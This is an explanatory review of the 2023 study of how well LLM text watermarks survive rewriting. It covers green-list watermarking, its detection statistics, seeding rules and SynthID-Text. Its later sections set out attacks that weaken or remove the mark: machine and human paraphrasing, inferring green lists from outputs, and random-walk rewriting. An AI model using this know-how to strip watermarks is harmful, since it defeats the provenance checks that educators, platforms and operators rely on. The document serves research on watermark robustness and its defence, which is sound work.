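# "On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models" (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023): whether a text watermark survives rewriting and mixing

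## The original watermark and how its detection is measured

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a language model's output that lets a program later recognise the text as machine-written. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), is a study of how well one such pattern survives when people or other models rewrite the text, or when someone pastes it into a longer document. The ten researchers, most of them at the University of Maryland, posted the study in June 2023, and it appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Several of them, including Kirchenbauer and Geiping, had proposed the watermark in January 2023 in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*.

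Without a watermark, a detector has to judge a text by its style. Watermarking requires the cooperation of whoever runs the model, but it lets the detector test for one exactly specified pattern.

### Writing the mark

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains 50,000 or more. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities.

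The original watermark changes the token scores before the next token is drawn. The program combines the preceding token with a secret key to seed a pseudo-random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list gets a fraction γ (gamma) of the vocabulary, one quarter in most of the reliability study's experiments. The program then adds a fixed bonus δ (delta), usually 2, to the score of every green token, applies the softmax, and draws a token as usual. It makes a new split at each position because the preceding token has changed. Seeding with only the preceding token is called LeftHash; the reliability study also tried SelfHash, which uses a wider context.

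Adding 2 to a logit multiplies the token's weight by e², about 7.4. When many tokens are equally plausible and a quarter of them are green, the chance of drawing a green one rises from 25 to 71 percent. Red tokens remain possible. In the January 2023 paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues began with a version that bans red tokens, but gave it up because it would stop the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack" whenever "Obama" was red.

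### Finding it again

The green list at any position depends only on the preceding token and the key. Anyone who has the key, the seeding rule and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) can therefore rebuild every list from the text and count the green tokens. Detection takes little compute because it does not require the model or the prompt. It does not require the value of δ either, so a company can change the strength of the watermark without changing the detector.

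A writer who knows nothing of the lists will land on a green token with probability γ. Over T tokens that gives γT green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √(γ(1−γ)T). The detector reports how many standard deviations the actual count G lies above the average:

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1−γ)T)

With γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6. If it contains 75, z is just over 4, and if it contains 100, z is about 8.2. A short passage can be enough for detection if the watermark is strong. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give an example of 36 tokens in which 28 are green, where chance predicts 9. They put the probability of this many green tokens in unmarked text at about 6 in 100 trillion.

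### Predictable text carries a weak mark

The bonus has little effect when the model is nearly certain of the next word. Suppose the model gives "Obama" a probability of 99 percent after "Barack". If "Obama" is red, a bonus of 2 raises the combined probability of the green alternatives from about 0.25 percent to about 1.8 percent, so the model still almost always writes "Obama". Averaged over all possible green and red lists, the word in this position is green about 26 percent of the time, barely more than the 25 percent expected in text without a watermark.

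Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured this openness with a quantity they named spike entropy, which is low when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability and high when the probability spreads over many. They proved a lower bound on the expected number of green tokens that grows with spike entropy, then checked it on about 500 generated texts of 200 tokens, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The bound was 142 green tokens per text on average, and the actual average was 159.5. A threshold of z = 4 detected the watermark in 98.4 percent of the texts, including all of the three quarters with the highest spike entropy.

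The texts the detector missed tended to be memorised passages or filled-in templates. One sports report followed the human original almost word for word and scored −1.13, slightly below the score expected by chance. No detector of this kind could have done better on it, because there were hardly any word choices for the watermark to influence.

Code has the same problem, because syntax determines so many of its tokens. In the reliability study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the watermark on GitHub code, legal texts, medical papers and patents, as well as news and Wikipedia. Code had the lowest z-scores for its length and legal texts also scored low, so both need longer passages for detection. *Preserving Structure, Strengthening Signals* (2026) describes two later code watermarks that account for this problem. SWEET leaves predictable tokens out, and EWD gives them less weight at detection.

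### False positives and repeated phrases

The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags. If green counts in human text follow the normal curve, about 3 texts in 100,000 score above 4, and 1 in 1,000 scores above 3.09. A teacher or platform that uses these rates to decide whether to accuse someone is relying on that assumption.

The normal curve is an approximation, and with γ = 0.25 it underestimates the chance of falsely flagging unwatermarked text. The exact (binomial) chance of 75 or more green tokens out of 200 is about 6 in 100,000, while the normal curve gives about 2 in 100,000 for the corresponding z of 4.08.

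Repetition is a bigger problem, because the z-test treats each token as an independent draw, while a repeated pair of words gets the same colour every time. Suppose a 200-token article contains "Barack Obama" 20 times and "Obama" is green after "Barack". A single random colour assignment then produces 20 green tokens and raises the expected z-score from 0 to about 2.4. In the January 2023 paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already suggested counting each sequence of words only at its first appearance and leaving repeats out of both G and T.

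To check this, Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured the threshold needed to hold false positives to 0.1 percent, which in theory is 3.09. In short texts it was close to 4, which they attribute to the poor fit of the normal curve. In longer texts it stayed above 3.09 when the detector counted repeats, but settled near 3.09 when the detector counted each sequence only once. The correction therefore works for long texts, but short texts still need a stricter threshold.

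The same summer, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*. They applied the detector to 100,000 Wikipedia texts under ten different keys, which gave a million results for each setting. The plain z-test produced far more false positives than theory predicted, especially at low false-positive rates. One unmarked text full of repeated tokens got a p-value (the probability of so high a score by chance) of 10⁻²¹. Fernandez and colleagues replaced the normal curve with the exact binomial calculation and counted each distinct token sequence only once. With both changes, the measured false-positive rates matched the theory for every scheme that uses at least one preceding token.

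*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) still uses the same binomial test and removes duplicates in the same way. This may not be enough, though, because some word sequences are common in all human writing, and an unlucky key can colour too many of them green. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) therefore recommends trying many keys on unmarked text and keeping one that avoids this problem. The language of the text also matters. On Chinese text, with a watermark that works on bytes instead of tokens, *ByteMark* (2026) reports that 5.1 percent of human samples scored above 2 when every repeat was counted, compared with a theoretical 2.28 percent.

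### What AUC measures, and what it leaves out

Most of the reliability study's results are AUC values. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

AUC is convenient for comparing attacks because it does not depend on a choice of threshold. But it averages over all thresholds, including, as *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) points out, those with false positive rates too high for practical use. A detector can therefore have a high AUC and still miss most watermarked texts at a strict threshold. Suppose human texts score 0 on average and watermarked texts 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is then 0.92, but a detector with its threshold at 4 would catch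 only about 2 percent of the watermarked texts.

This happens with real detectors. Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024), in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, tested seven detectors that work without watermarks. On one task, a detector with an AUC of 0.89 caught under 20 percent of machine-generated texts at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

The samples are also far too small to verify a very low false positive rate by counting. Kirchenbauer and colleagues based each AUC figure on somewhat more than 500 watermarked and 500 human texts, which is plenty for an AUC. But with 500 human texts, one false alarm is a rate of 0.2 percent, and even zero false alarms would show only that the true rate is probably below 0.74 percent, by the calculation in *TANGO* (2026). The reliability study's appendix includes curves at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent,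 but the rate of 1 in 100,000 in its abstract must rely on the theoretical curve.

### What the January 2023 paper had tested

The January 2023 paper contains one experiment on edited text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 watermarked texts of 200 tokens, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, and attacked them with T5-Large, a smaller language model that can fill gaps. They blanked out a random word, had T5 propose 20 replacements based on the surrounding text, and substituted one that differed from the original. They repeated this until they had replaced a set share of the words.

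When 10 percent of the words were replaced, the AUC fell by only 0.01. But the same paper's appendix reports larger drops in detection at fixed thresholds, from 98.4 to 81.9 percent at z = 4 and from 97.7 to 57.7 percent at z = 5. With 30 percent of the words replaced, detection at z = 4 fell to 35.3 percent. This also reduced the quality of the text, roughly tripling its perplexity (a measure of how poorly another language model predicts it).

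Swapping single words is a mild form of editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues placed rewriting by hand outside the threat they studied, and assumed that an attacker would have only weaker models than the watermarked one. They also listed open questions, two of which the reliability study takes up. Which seeding rules keep the mark alive when someone edits the text? And how should a detector find a short watermarked span inside a long unmarked document? (The study's answer to the second is a windowed detector called WinMax.)

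### How much text detection needs

Kirchenbauer and colleagues argue that a watermark's robustness should be described by how much text a detector needs, not by a single accuracy figure. Their argument starts with an editor who lacks the key and so cannot tell green tokens from red. The new words this editor adds are green at the ordinary rate γ. Under LeftHash, though, wherever two neighbouring tokens survive together, the second keeps its original colour, so some excess of green should remain unless the editor breaks up every such pair.

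Call the relative excess ε (epsilon), so that the edited text has G = γT(1+ε) green tokens. Put this into the z-score and the numerator becomes εγT, which gives

z = ε √(γT / (1−γ))

and, solved for the length,

T = z²(1−γ) / (ε²γ)

With z = 4 and γ = 0.25, this comes to 48/ε². In the worked example, half the tokens were green, twice the expected number, so ε = 1 and 48 tokens are enough. If editing leaves only a quarter of the token pairs in such a text intact and the rest behaves like unmarked text, ε falls to 0.25 and detection requires 768 tokens. At ε = 0.1 it requires 4,800. Halving ε quadruples the number of tokens required, and if ε reaches zero, no amount of text is enough.

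These lengths are optimistic because the average score at each one only equals the threshold, so about half of such texts would score below it and go undetected. Detecting 95 percent of them at the same threshold takes roughly twice as many tokens, about 1,600 for ε = 0.25 and about 9,700 for ε = 0.1, assuming that tokens are independent and ε is the same in every text. Real edits also vary, and a text that was edited unusually thoroughly will need to be longer still.

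## Which preceding tokens should seed the green list

The context width h is the number of preceding tokens that seed the green list. With h = 1, as in LeftHash, the same green list always applies after the word "the". Someone who collects enough marked text can begin to work out the lists that follow common words, even without the key, and then use them to rewrite a text and remove its excess of green tokens. A wider context makes the lists harder to work out because each one depends on a particular sequence of words, and most sequences are rare. In the January 2023 paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimated that tabulating every list by brute force takes |V|^(1+h) tokens, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is 2.5 billion at h = 1 and about 3 × 10²³ at h = 4.

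But a wide context makes the watermark fragile. If five preceding tokens seed each list and an editor changes one token, the lists at the next five positions all change. If half the vocabulary is green and the tokens there were all green before the edit, about 2.5 of them turn red on average, although the editor didn't touch them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues called this effect "attack amplification" and advised a width of 2 or 3 for any rule that hashes the whole context together.

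A narrow context also makes the text more repetitive, because it favours the same word pairs again and again. A wide context is therefore better for secrecy and variety, but a narrow one makes the watermark more robust.

### The Additive, Skip and Min rules

In the reliability study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues looked for a rule that uses a wide context without being fragile. They compared three ways of turning h preceding tokens into one seed. In the formulas, x₁ is the ID number of the token just before the new one, and xₕ is that of the token farthest back. The letter s stands for a secret number, and P for a function that turns an integer into a random-looking one.

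- Additive: f = P(s · (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₕ))
- Skip: f = P(s · xₕ)
- Min: f = the smallest of P(s · x₁), P(s · x₂), …, P(s · xₕ)

Additive extends the original rule by summing the tokens in the context. Reordering them leaves the sum unchanged, but replacing any one of them changes the sum and therefore the seed. Skip uses only the token farthest back, so replacing the tokens in between doesn't affect the seed. Inserting or deleting a token in between can change the seed, because a different token is then h places back. Min hashes each token separately and keeps the lowest value, so the seed changes only if the token with that value is removed or a new token has a lower one. At h = 1 all three formulas reduce to P(s · x₁), which is LeftHash.

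### How SelfHash colours a token

SelfHash uses the Min rule with h = 4 and also makes each candidate for the next token part of its own seed. The program cannot draw up a single list in advance, so it tests the candidates one at a time:

1. Hash each of the four preceding tokens and keep the lowest value, f(x).
2. For a candidate token k, multiply f(x) by P(k), the candidate's own hash. The product is the seed for k.
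3. Shuffle the vocabulary with that seed and take the first quarter (or whatever γ is) as a temporary green list.
4. If k is on this list, add the bonus δ to its score. If not, leave the score alone.
5. After testing the candidates, apply the softmax and draw a token as usual.

Suppose the likely next words in a sentence about the weather are "cold", "warm" and "awful". Each word helps produce its own seed, which shuffles the vocabulary differently and gives a different green list. "Cold" may be on its own list while "warm" is not. With γ = 0.25, a quarter of candidates are on their own green lists on average.

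Testing the whole vocabulary would take 50,000 shuffles for every token generated. Kirchenbauer and colleagues test only the 40 highest-scoring candidates, since the bonus is unlikely to make much difference to the others. Detection takes less computation because the token is already in the text, so the detector needs one seed and one shuffle per position.

A forerunner of SelfHash appears in the January 2023 paper. Kirchenbauer and colleagues hashed the candidate together with each preceding token in turn and used the pair with the lowest hash value to determine the candidate's colour. The program checked candidates in order of likelihood and chose the first green one. If the scores fell more than δ below the top score before it found one, it chose the most likely token, which was red. SelfHash extends the idea to any method of sampling tokens.

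### How much of the colouring survives an edit

To compare the rules, suppose each token independently survives editing with probability 0.7, and an unrelated token replaces each one that doesn't. A position is certain to keep its original colour only if its token survives and its seed stays the same. Otherwise, its colour is as random as in unmarked text.

LeftHash requires two neighbouring tokens to survive, which happens at 0.7² = 49 percent of positions. Additive with h = 4 requires five in a row, which happens at only 0.7⁵ ≈ 17 percent. Skip does as well as LeftHash here only because this model of editing has no insertions or deletions.

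With Min, if r of the four context tokens change, there are four original hash values and r new ones. The seed stays the same only if the lowest of these 4 + r values belongs to one of the 4 − r unchanged tokens. Each value is equally likely to be the lowest, so the probability that the seed stays the same is (4 − r)/(4 + r).

| Context tokens replaced (r) | Probability of this many | Chance that the seed survives |
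| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 24.0% | 1 |
| 1 | 41.2% | 3/5 |
| 2 | 26.5% | 1/3 |
| 3 | 7.6% | 1/7 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 0 |

Weighting the last column by the middle one gives 58.6 percent. The token at the position itself must also survive, so Min keeps the original colouring at 0.7 × 58.6 = 41 percent of positions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues are slightly more optimistic about Min because they ignore the chance that a replacement token has the lowest hash. They put the chance of an unchanged seed at 50 percent when two of the four tokens are missing.

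If the watermark starts out equally strong, the inverse-square rule for text length implies that Additive at h = 4 needs about 8.5 times as much edited text as LeftHash to be detected, while Min needs about 1.4 times as much. However, real editors tend to rewrite some phrases completely and leave others alone, which disrupts wide contexts less than randomly scattered edits do.

### What the experiments found

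To test the rules, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase watermarked text, then plotted the AUC for each rule at several context widths without tabulating the values. With a strong bonus of δ = 4, narrow contexts gave the best detection. As the context widened, Skip and Min still performed well while Additive got worse, much as the simple model predicts.

In a second set of runs with δ = 2, SelfHash had the highest AUC at every width, beating LeftHash at h = 4. Under the model, though, SelfHash's colouring should survive at 41 percent of positions, compared with 49 percent for LeftHash, because SelfHash takes its context token by the Min rule. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report that the Min rule works best with the candidate's own hash multiplied in, but they do not explain why. The Min rule is unlikely to be the whole reason, because SelfHash also led at a width of 1, where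 there is only one token to choose from.

Perhaps SelfHash puts more signal into the text to begin with. In short answers to quiz questions, its average z-score was higher than LeftHash's on both models tested, 0.98 against 0.47 on one and 1.28 against 1.19 on the other. These are weak signals in very short texts, so they are only weak evidence for this explanation.

*AutoMark* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026) comes close to the question but doesn't settle it. It tested a rule that hashes the candidate and the preceding token as an unordered pair. This rule was much more robust than the paper's standard two-token context, but the quality of the text was much lower. The rule also shortened the context from two tokens to one, which would increase robustness by itself.

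Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured text variety by taking the fraction of distinct word sequences at each length, multiplying these fractions together, and computing −log(1 − product), so a higher score means less repetition. At δ = 4, all three rules produced less varied text with narrow contexts. With wider contexts, Min produced less variety than Additive or Skip. This is likely because a common word with a low hash value seeds the green list at all four positions after it every time it occurs, so the same few lists recur.

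SelfHash at h = 4 produced text as varied as LeftHash at h = 1 and was more robust, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues count in its favour. But LeftHash is a weak baseline for variety. When they compared nine watermark strengths on about 500 texts each, both LeftHash and the SelfHash variants became more repetitive as the watermark grew stronger. Skip and Min with wide contexts and no self-hashing gave more varied text. SelfHash also shifted the meaning of the output further from the unmarked model's text, although up to a z-score of 10 the shift under every rule was smaller than the usual difference between the unmarked model and a human writer.

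The quiz questions, taken from the factual question set TriviaQA, tested whether the watermark makes a model less accurate. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat answered the first 1,000 questions, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the right name or phrase. Accuracy was 0.523 without a watermark, 0.517 with LeftHash and 0.524 with SelfHash. Each score has a standard error of about 0.016, so these differences are within sampling error. The test is also not demanding, because factual answers leave little choice of words, and z-scores below 1 show that the watermark had hardly changed the text. The result therefore doesn't show that accuracy would hold up in longer writing, where the bonus affects many more words.

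### Does a wider context keep the rules secret?

The reliability study assumes that the person rewriting the text does not know the hashing rule. Yet most of its experiments use LeftHash, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider too easy to work out if the watermark has to stay secret. They offer SelfHash as a more secure alternative.

Rules such as Additive produce an enormous number of green lists at h = 4 because all four preceding tokens shape the seed. Under SelfHash, a token's colour depends only on that token and one of the four before it. There are no more such pairs than under LeftHash, and the wider context protects them only by hiding which of the four tokens counts. SelfHash gets much of its robustness from depending on just one earlier token, so it cannot also have the full secrecy of a four-token context.

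Later researchers still accept the general trade-off. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) says that wider contexts give better secrecy and narrower ones give better robustness. But *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that other researchers have inferred watermark rules from a model's outputs even at h = 4. A wider context therefore makes the rules harder to discover but does not guarantee that they stay secret. For further protection, the January 2023 paper had suggested using several keys, picking one at random for each text, and having the detector try them all.

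### A single fixed list: Unigram-Watermark

*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) appeared in the same month as the reliability study and proposed choosing the green list without using any preceding tokens. Its Unigram-Watermark uses the key to draw one green list for every position in every text. The bonus and the z-test stay the same.

A token now keeps its colour whenever it survives, so in the model above the colouring persists at 70 percent of positions, compared with 49 percent for LeftHash. Zhao and colleagues proved that their scheme is twice as robust to edits as the original. Replacing one token can change two colours under LeftHash, that token's and the next one's, but only one under Unigram-Watermark. If someone replaces every second word, LeftHash has no intact pairs left, but a fixed list can still score half the original words.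 Reordering the words does not change the score under a fixed list.

Using a single list makes the watermark harder to keep secret, because an observer has only one list to learn. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and still put robustness first. They argue that a useful attack is surprisingly difficult without access to the original model, and that the operator can replace the list from time to time. The detector would then have to test each text against every list used so far, and each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm.

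A fixed list also makes false positives harder to control. If "the" and "of" happen to be green, they are green in all human writing too, and a longer text does not average this out. Fernandez and colleagues found their match with theory in schemes that use at least one preceding token, so the result does not extend to Unigram-Watermark.

### Four tokens and no repeats: SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind made nearly the opposite choice for SynthID-Text, the watermark in its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a seed that combines the key with a hash of the last four tokens. SynthID-Text picks each token by a knockout tournament, without a green list or a bonus added to any score.

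In a small version with three rounds, the program draws eight candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities, possibly with repeats. The seed gives every token a random-looking score of 0 or 1 for each round. In each round, the program pairs off the remaining candidates and keeps the one with the higher score in each pair, breaking ties at random. Four candidates remain after the first round, two after the second, and the winner of the third becomes the next token. The experiments mostly used 30 rounds. Winning tokens score higher than chance predicts, so a program can detect the watermark by recomputing the scores of the tokens in a text and averaging them.

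With two candidates in each match, the tournament does not favour any token on average over all possible seeds, so each next token keeps the probability the model gave it. This guarantee fails when a seed repeats, because the same tokens are favoured again. Such repeated bias can send a model into loops. SynthID-Text therefore records the four-token contexts it has already used in a response, and when one recurs, it draws the next token without the watermark.

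This protects quality well. Dathathri and colleagues compared about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings. The masking also limits the harm from repeated phrases, which a wide context already makes rare. But a hash of four tokens changes when any of them changes. In the 70 percent model, the original scores remain at only 17 percent of positions, as with Additive. This figure measures how easily edits disrupt the seeds, not how much text detection needs, because each surviving token has up to 30 scores instead of one colour. Desyatirikov (2026) notes in *Watermark Claims Under Test* that Anthropic has not disclosed the context length or masking rules of the version it uses for Claude.

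### Context width in recent work

The clearest recent measurements come from *WeaveMark* (2026), a watermark that hides a short message in the text instead of a yes-or-no signal. The experiment counted how often the detector recovered an entire 16-bit message from a 200-token text.

| Change to the text | h = 2 | h = 3 | h = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| 20% of words substituted | 40.7% | 21.4% | 9.9% |
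| 20% deleted | 73.0% | 50.7% | 23.7% |
| 20% copy-paste attack | 95.7% | 96.9% | 97.4% |

Scattered edits do far more damage when more preceding tokens seed the green list, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues predicted in January 2023. If a fifth of the tokens change independently, the share of positions with their token and context intact falls from 51 percent at h = 2 to 33 percent at h = 4. Message recovery falls much faster because one wrong bit spoils the whole message, so ordinary detection should fall less sharply. Copying and pasting breaks contexts only at the edges of the pasted passage, so the number of seeding tokens hardly matters in that case. *WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) also reports that using more preceding tokens makes the watermark less robust under attack, and it uses two, as WeaveMark does.

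A context can also be too narrow. *DHMark* (2026), a watermark built on public-key cryptography, worked much worse with no context than with some, and did no better with eight tokens than with four. Gloaguen and colleagues found that with contexts of zero or one token, many more combinations of context and token repeat. The detector skips repeats, so it has less text to analyze, which can cancel out the gain in robustness.

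Experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the number of preceding tokens need not be fixed. They had AI agents design more than 50 watermarks, then tested the components separately. One of the agents' rules uses a single preceding token if that token is rare and two if it is common, because rare words seldom produce repeats. Another starts with a one-token context and lengthens it only when the response has already used that context. Both were more robust than a fixed two-token context, and the second kept most of the robustness of a one-token context with a small loss in quality.

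ConcordMark, one of the two best designs, uses a refined version of the second rule. On English text from Llama-3.1-8B, at a false positive rate of 1 percent, its basic detector caught 42 percent of texts after synonym substitution, compared with 10 percent for SynthID-Text. ConcordMark differs from SynthID-Text in other ways, so the flexible context accounts for only part of that gain.

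## Rewriting by machines and by people

To test machine rewriting, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA continue news articles with the standard watermark (LeftHash, γ = 0.25, δ = 2). Two other models then rewrote the results: GPT-3.5, a version of the model behind ChatGPT, and Dipper, an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model introduced in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). Dipper's settings allow anything from slight edits to an almost unrelated text, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues chose a moderate setting.

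Before rewriting, the AUC was above 0.999. Rewriting lowered it by 0.05 to 0.15 for texts of 200 tokens and by less than 0.1 for texts of 600 tokens.

### Why some of the watermark survives

Under LeftHash, the signal survives wherever two neighbouring tokens stay together, and paraphrasers rarely break up every pair. They keep names, technical terms and stock phrases. Long words often consist of several tokens, so reusing a single word can also preserve a pair.

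But the names and technical terms that survive paraphrasing may carry less than their share of the watermark, because they are often predictable. Most of the signal is in words the model could choose more freely, which a paraphraser can also change more easily.

GPT-3.5 also shortened the texts, which makes its results harder to interpret. Texts of 200 tokens were roughly 170 to 190 tokens long after rewriting. But texts of 600 tokens shrank to about 500 with Dipper and only about 300 with GPT-3.5, which tended to summarise long passages even when told to keep the length. Halving a text lowers its expected z-score by 29 percent even if the share of green tokens stays the same. The drop in AUC therefore reflects both a weaker watermark and less text to test. A summary also leaves out information, so it may not be acceptable to someone who needs the whole text.

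Kirchenbauer and colleagues also plotted AUC against the number of tokens the detector had seen, and reported that it recovers to above 0.9 by 600 tokens. For GPT-3.5, the values near 600 tokens come only from the minority of rewrites that stayed long. GPT-3.5 may have changed those texts least, which would make the recovery look better than it is. The main result doesn't depend on these long rewrites, because AUC was also about 0.9 or higher for whole rewritten texts whose originals had 600 tokens.

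### Code, legal text and strict thresholds

A chart in the appendix shows that code and legal texts, which start with a weaker watermark, also had lower AUCs than news after rewriting. According to the text beside the chart, legal writing and medical papers are both about as detectable as news after paraphrasing, which seems right for medical papers but contradicts the chart for legal writing. GPT-3.5 weakened detection more than Dipper in about 8 of 12 combinations of model and text type, too few for Kirchenbauer and colleagues to call it the stronger paraphraser.

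The share of rewritten texts the detector catches at a low false positive rate matters more to anyone who wants to use it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues plotted this share at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent but did not report the numbers. If human and watermarked scores followed normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.9 would mean catching only about 10 percent of the rewritten texts at that rate, though real scores may not follow such curves.

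### The human rewriting study

Fourteen computer science graduate students spent one 90-minute session rewriting watermarked answers by hand. They knew the answers were watermarked and were asked to make the watermark undetectable while keeping the meaning and length. They could spend up to ten minutes on each answer and could use a dictionary but not AI writing tools. The three people whose rewrites had the lowest detection scores won $100 gift cards.

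Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA, wrote the answers, explaining questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" in 200 to 300 words. Its word choices are more predictable than LLaMA's, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised δ from 2 to 4 to get a strong enough watermark. When many tokens are equally plausible, the increase raises the chance of a green token from 71 to 95 percent. From 2,758 questions, they selected 60 with answers longer than 200 tokens and z-scores above 9, and filtered out answers that were repetitive or too far in meaning from a human answer.

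The students were better at removing the watermark than GPT-3.5 or Dipper, and their paraphrases scored highly on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. The detector still found the watermark in their writing after about 800 tokens on average. The abstract gives this result for a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, which requires a z-score of about 4.26, but the appendix uses a slightly looser threshold of 4.

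A z-score of 4 at 800 tokens means that about 31 percent of the tokens were green, compared with 25 percent in unmarked text. An original answer of 300 tokens with a z-score of 9 would have been about 47 percent green. By this estimate, the students cut the excess over 25 percent by nearly three quarters, and the detector needed a lot of text to detect what remained.

Individual writers' results varied widely around the average. Two writers barely affected the watermark, and the detector found it after about 250 tokens. Another rewrote the answers thoroughly and did not submit enough text for detection. A fourth finished too few answers for a fair comparison.

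### What 800 tokens means

Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated each score over all the passages a student had rewritten, not over single answers. Here, 800 tokens is two or three answers. If the average score reaches 4 at 800 tokens, it is only about 2.4 for a single answer of 300 tokens, which would pass the threshold about 7 percent of the time. A rewritten essay could be long enough to detect by itself. For shorter pieces, someone using the detector would need several texts and a reason to believe they came from the same person.

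The paper is also inconsistent about how long 800 tokens is. Its appendix equates 800 tokens with about 500 words, but its conclusion says that people cannot reliably remove the watermark from 1,000 words. By the appendix's conversions, 1,000 words would be 1,250 to 1,600 tokens.

Starting with strongly watermarked answers also makes the result more favourable. That choice was reasonable for measuring how much of a watermark people can remove, since a weak one would leave little to measure, but a deployed model also writes answers with weak watermarks. If an answer starts with half the excess of green tokens and loses the same proportion to rewriting, detection takes four times as much text, or about 3,200 tokens instead of 800.

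The stronger watermark also made the text less appealing to readers. Nine other students compared watermarked and unwatermarked Vicuna answers of similar length, none of them rewritten, and preferred the unwatermarked answer in 109 of 177 comparisons, or 62 percent. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this a weak majority, but if the ratings were independent, an even split of opinion would produce a gap this large only about 2 times in 1,000. The best evidence that the watermark survives human rewriting therefore comes from a setting at which readers preferred the text without it, and nobody in the study rewrote text by hand at δ = 2.

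### Could a perfect paraphraser remove any watermark?

In March 2023, three months before the reliability study, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argued that detection has a mathematical limit. Their theorem uses the total variation distance, TV, between human and machine text. This is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. For every possible detector,

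AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At a total variation distance of 0.1, for example, no detector can have an AUC above 0.595. Sadasivan and colleagues expect this distance to shrink as models get better at imitating people. They also argue that a paraphraser could remove any watermark if it sampled freely from all texts with the same content, because its choices would not depend on the green lists.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues answered partly that longer texts are easier to detect. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that a small TV for one sample can become large for many. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) adds that TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. The students' rewrites illustrate this. If tokens are green 31 percent of the time instead of 25 percent, TV for the colour of a single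 token is 0.06, and the AUC from one token cannot exceed 0.56. With 800 independent tokens, the AUC is above 0.99.

They also argued that a watermark can work even if a model imitates human writing perfectly. Most prompts have many good answers, and two mathematicians can write the same proof in different words. The watermark steers the model towards some of these answers, and the detector checks for them. This is a good reply to the claim about ever more human-like models, but it doesn't help against the ideal paraphraser, which would undo the steering. To that objection, they replied only that nobody had shown such a paraphraser, and that even GPT-3.5, a stronger model than LLaMA-7B, had left enough of the watermark to detect.

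That reply depends on the paraphrasers of the time. A later version of the paper by Sadasivan and colleagues reports that repeated machine paraphrasing cut detection of the green-list watermark from 99.3 to 9.7 percent, on passages of about 300 tokens and at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The rewriting did not preserve the content perfectly. Human raters gave one of the top two grades for preserving content to 70 percent of the passages rewritten by Dipper and 83 percent of those rewritten by a Llama 2 chat model.

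The two results are compatible. A detection rate of 9.7 percent corresponds to an average z-score of about 1, if the scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the same small excess continued in longer texts, the average would reach 4 at around 4,500 tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' claim that enough text reveals the watermark could then still hold, but few essays, reviews or posts are that long.

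### Watermarks in the Sand

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) made a more general case against watermarks. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the text. A weak watermark only has to survive specified changes, such as a limited number of edits. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker can do two things. The first is to judge whether a text is a good answer to the prompt. The second is to make random changes that often preserve quality and, when repeated, lead quickly from one good answer to almost any other.

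Under these assumptions, the attacker keeps changing the text and rejects any change that makes it worse. After enough steps, the result is close to a random good answer and no longer depends on the original text. Since a detector with few false positives flags only a small fraction of all good answers, the final text will almost certainly escape detection. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or even the type of watermark.

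Someone trying to remove a watermark doesn't always have to preserve the text's meaning. A person who needs an essay can accept a different one that would get the same grade, whereas the students in the reliability study had to preserve the content. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack that allowed such changes on Llama-2-7B and lowered the green-list watermark's average z-score from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4 judged the originals only slightly better, but this comparison covered only texts from which the attack had removed the watermark.
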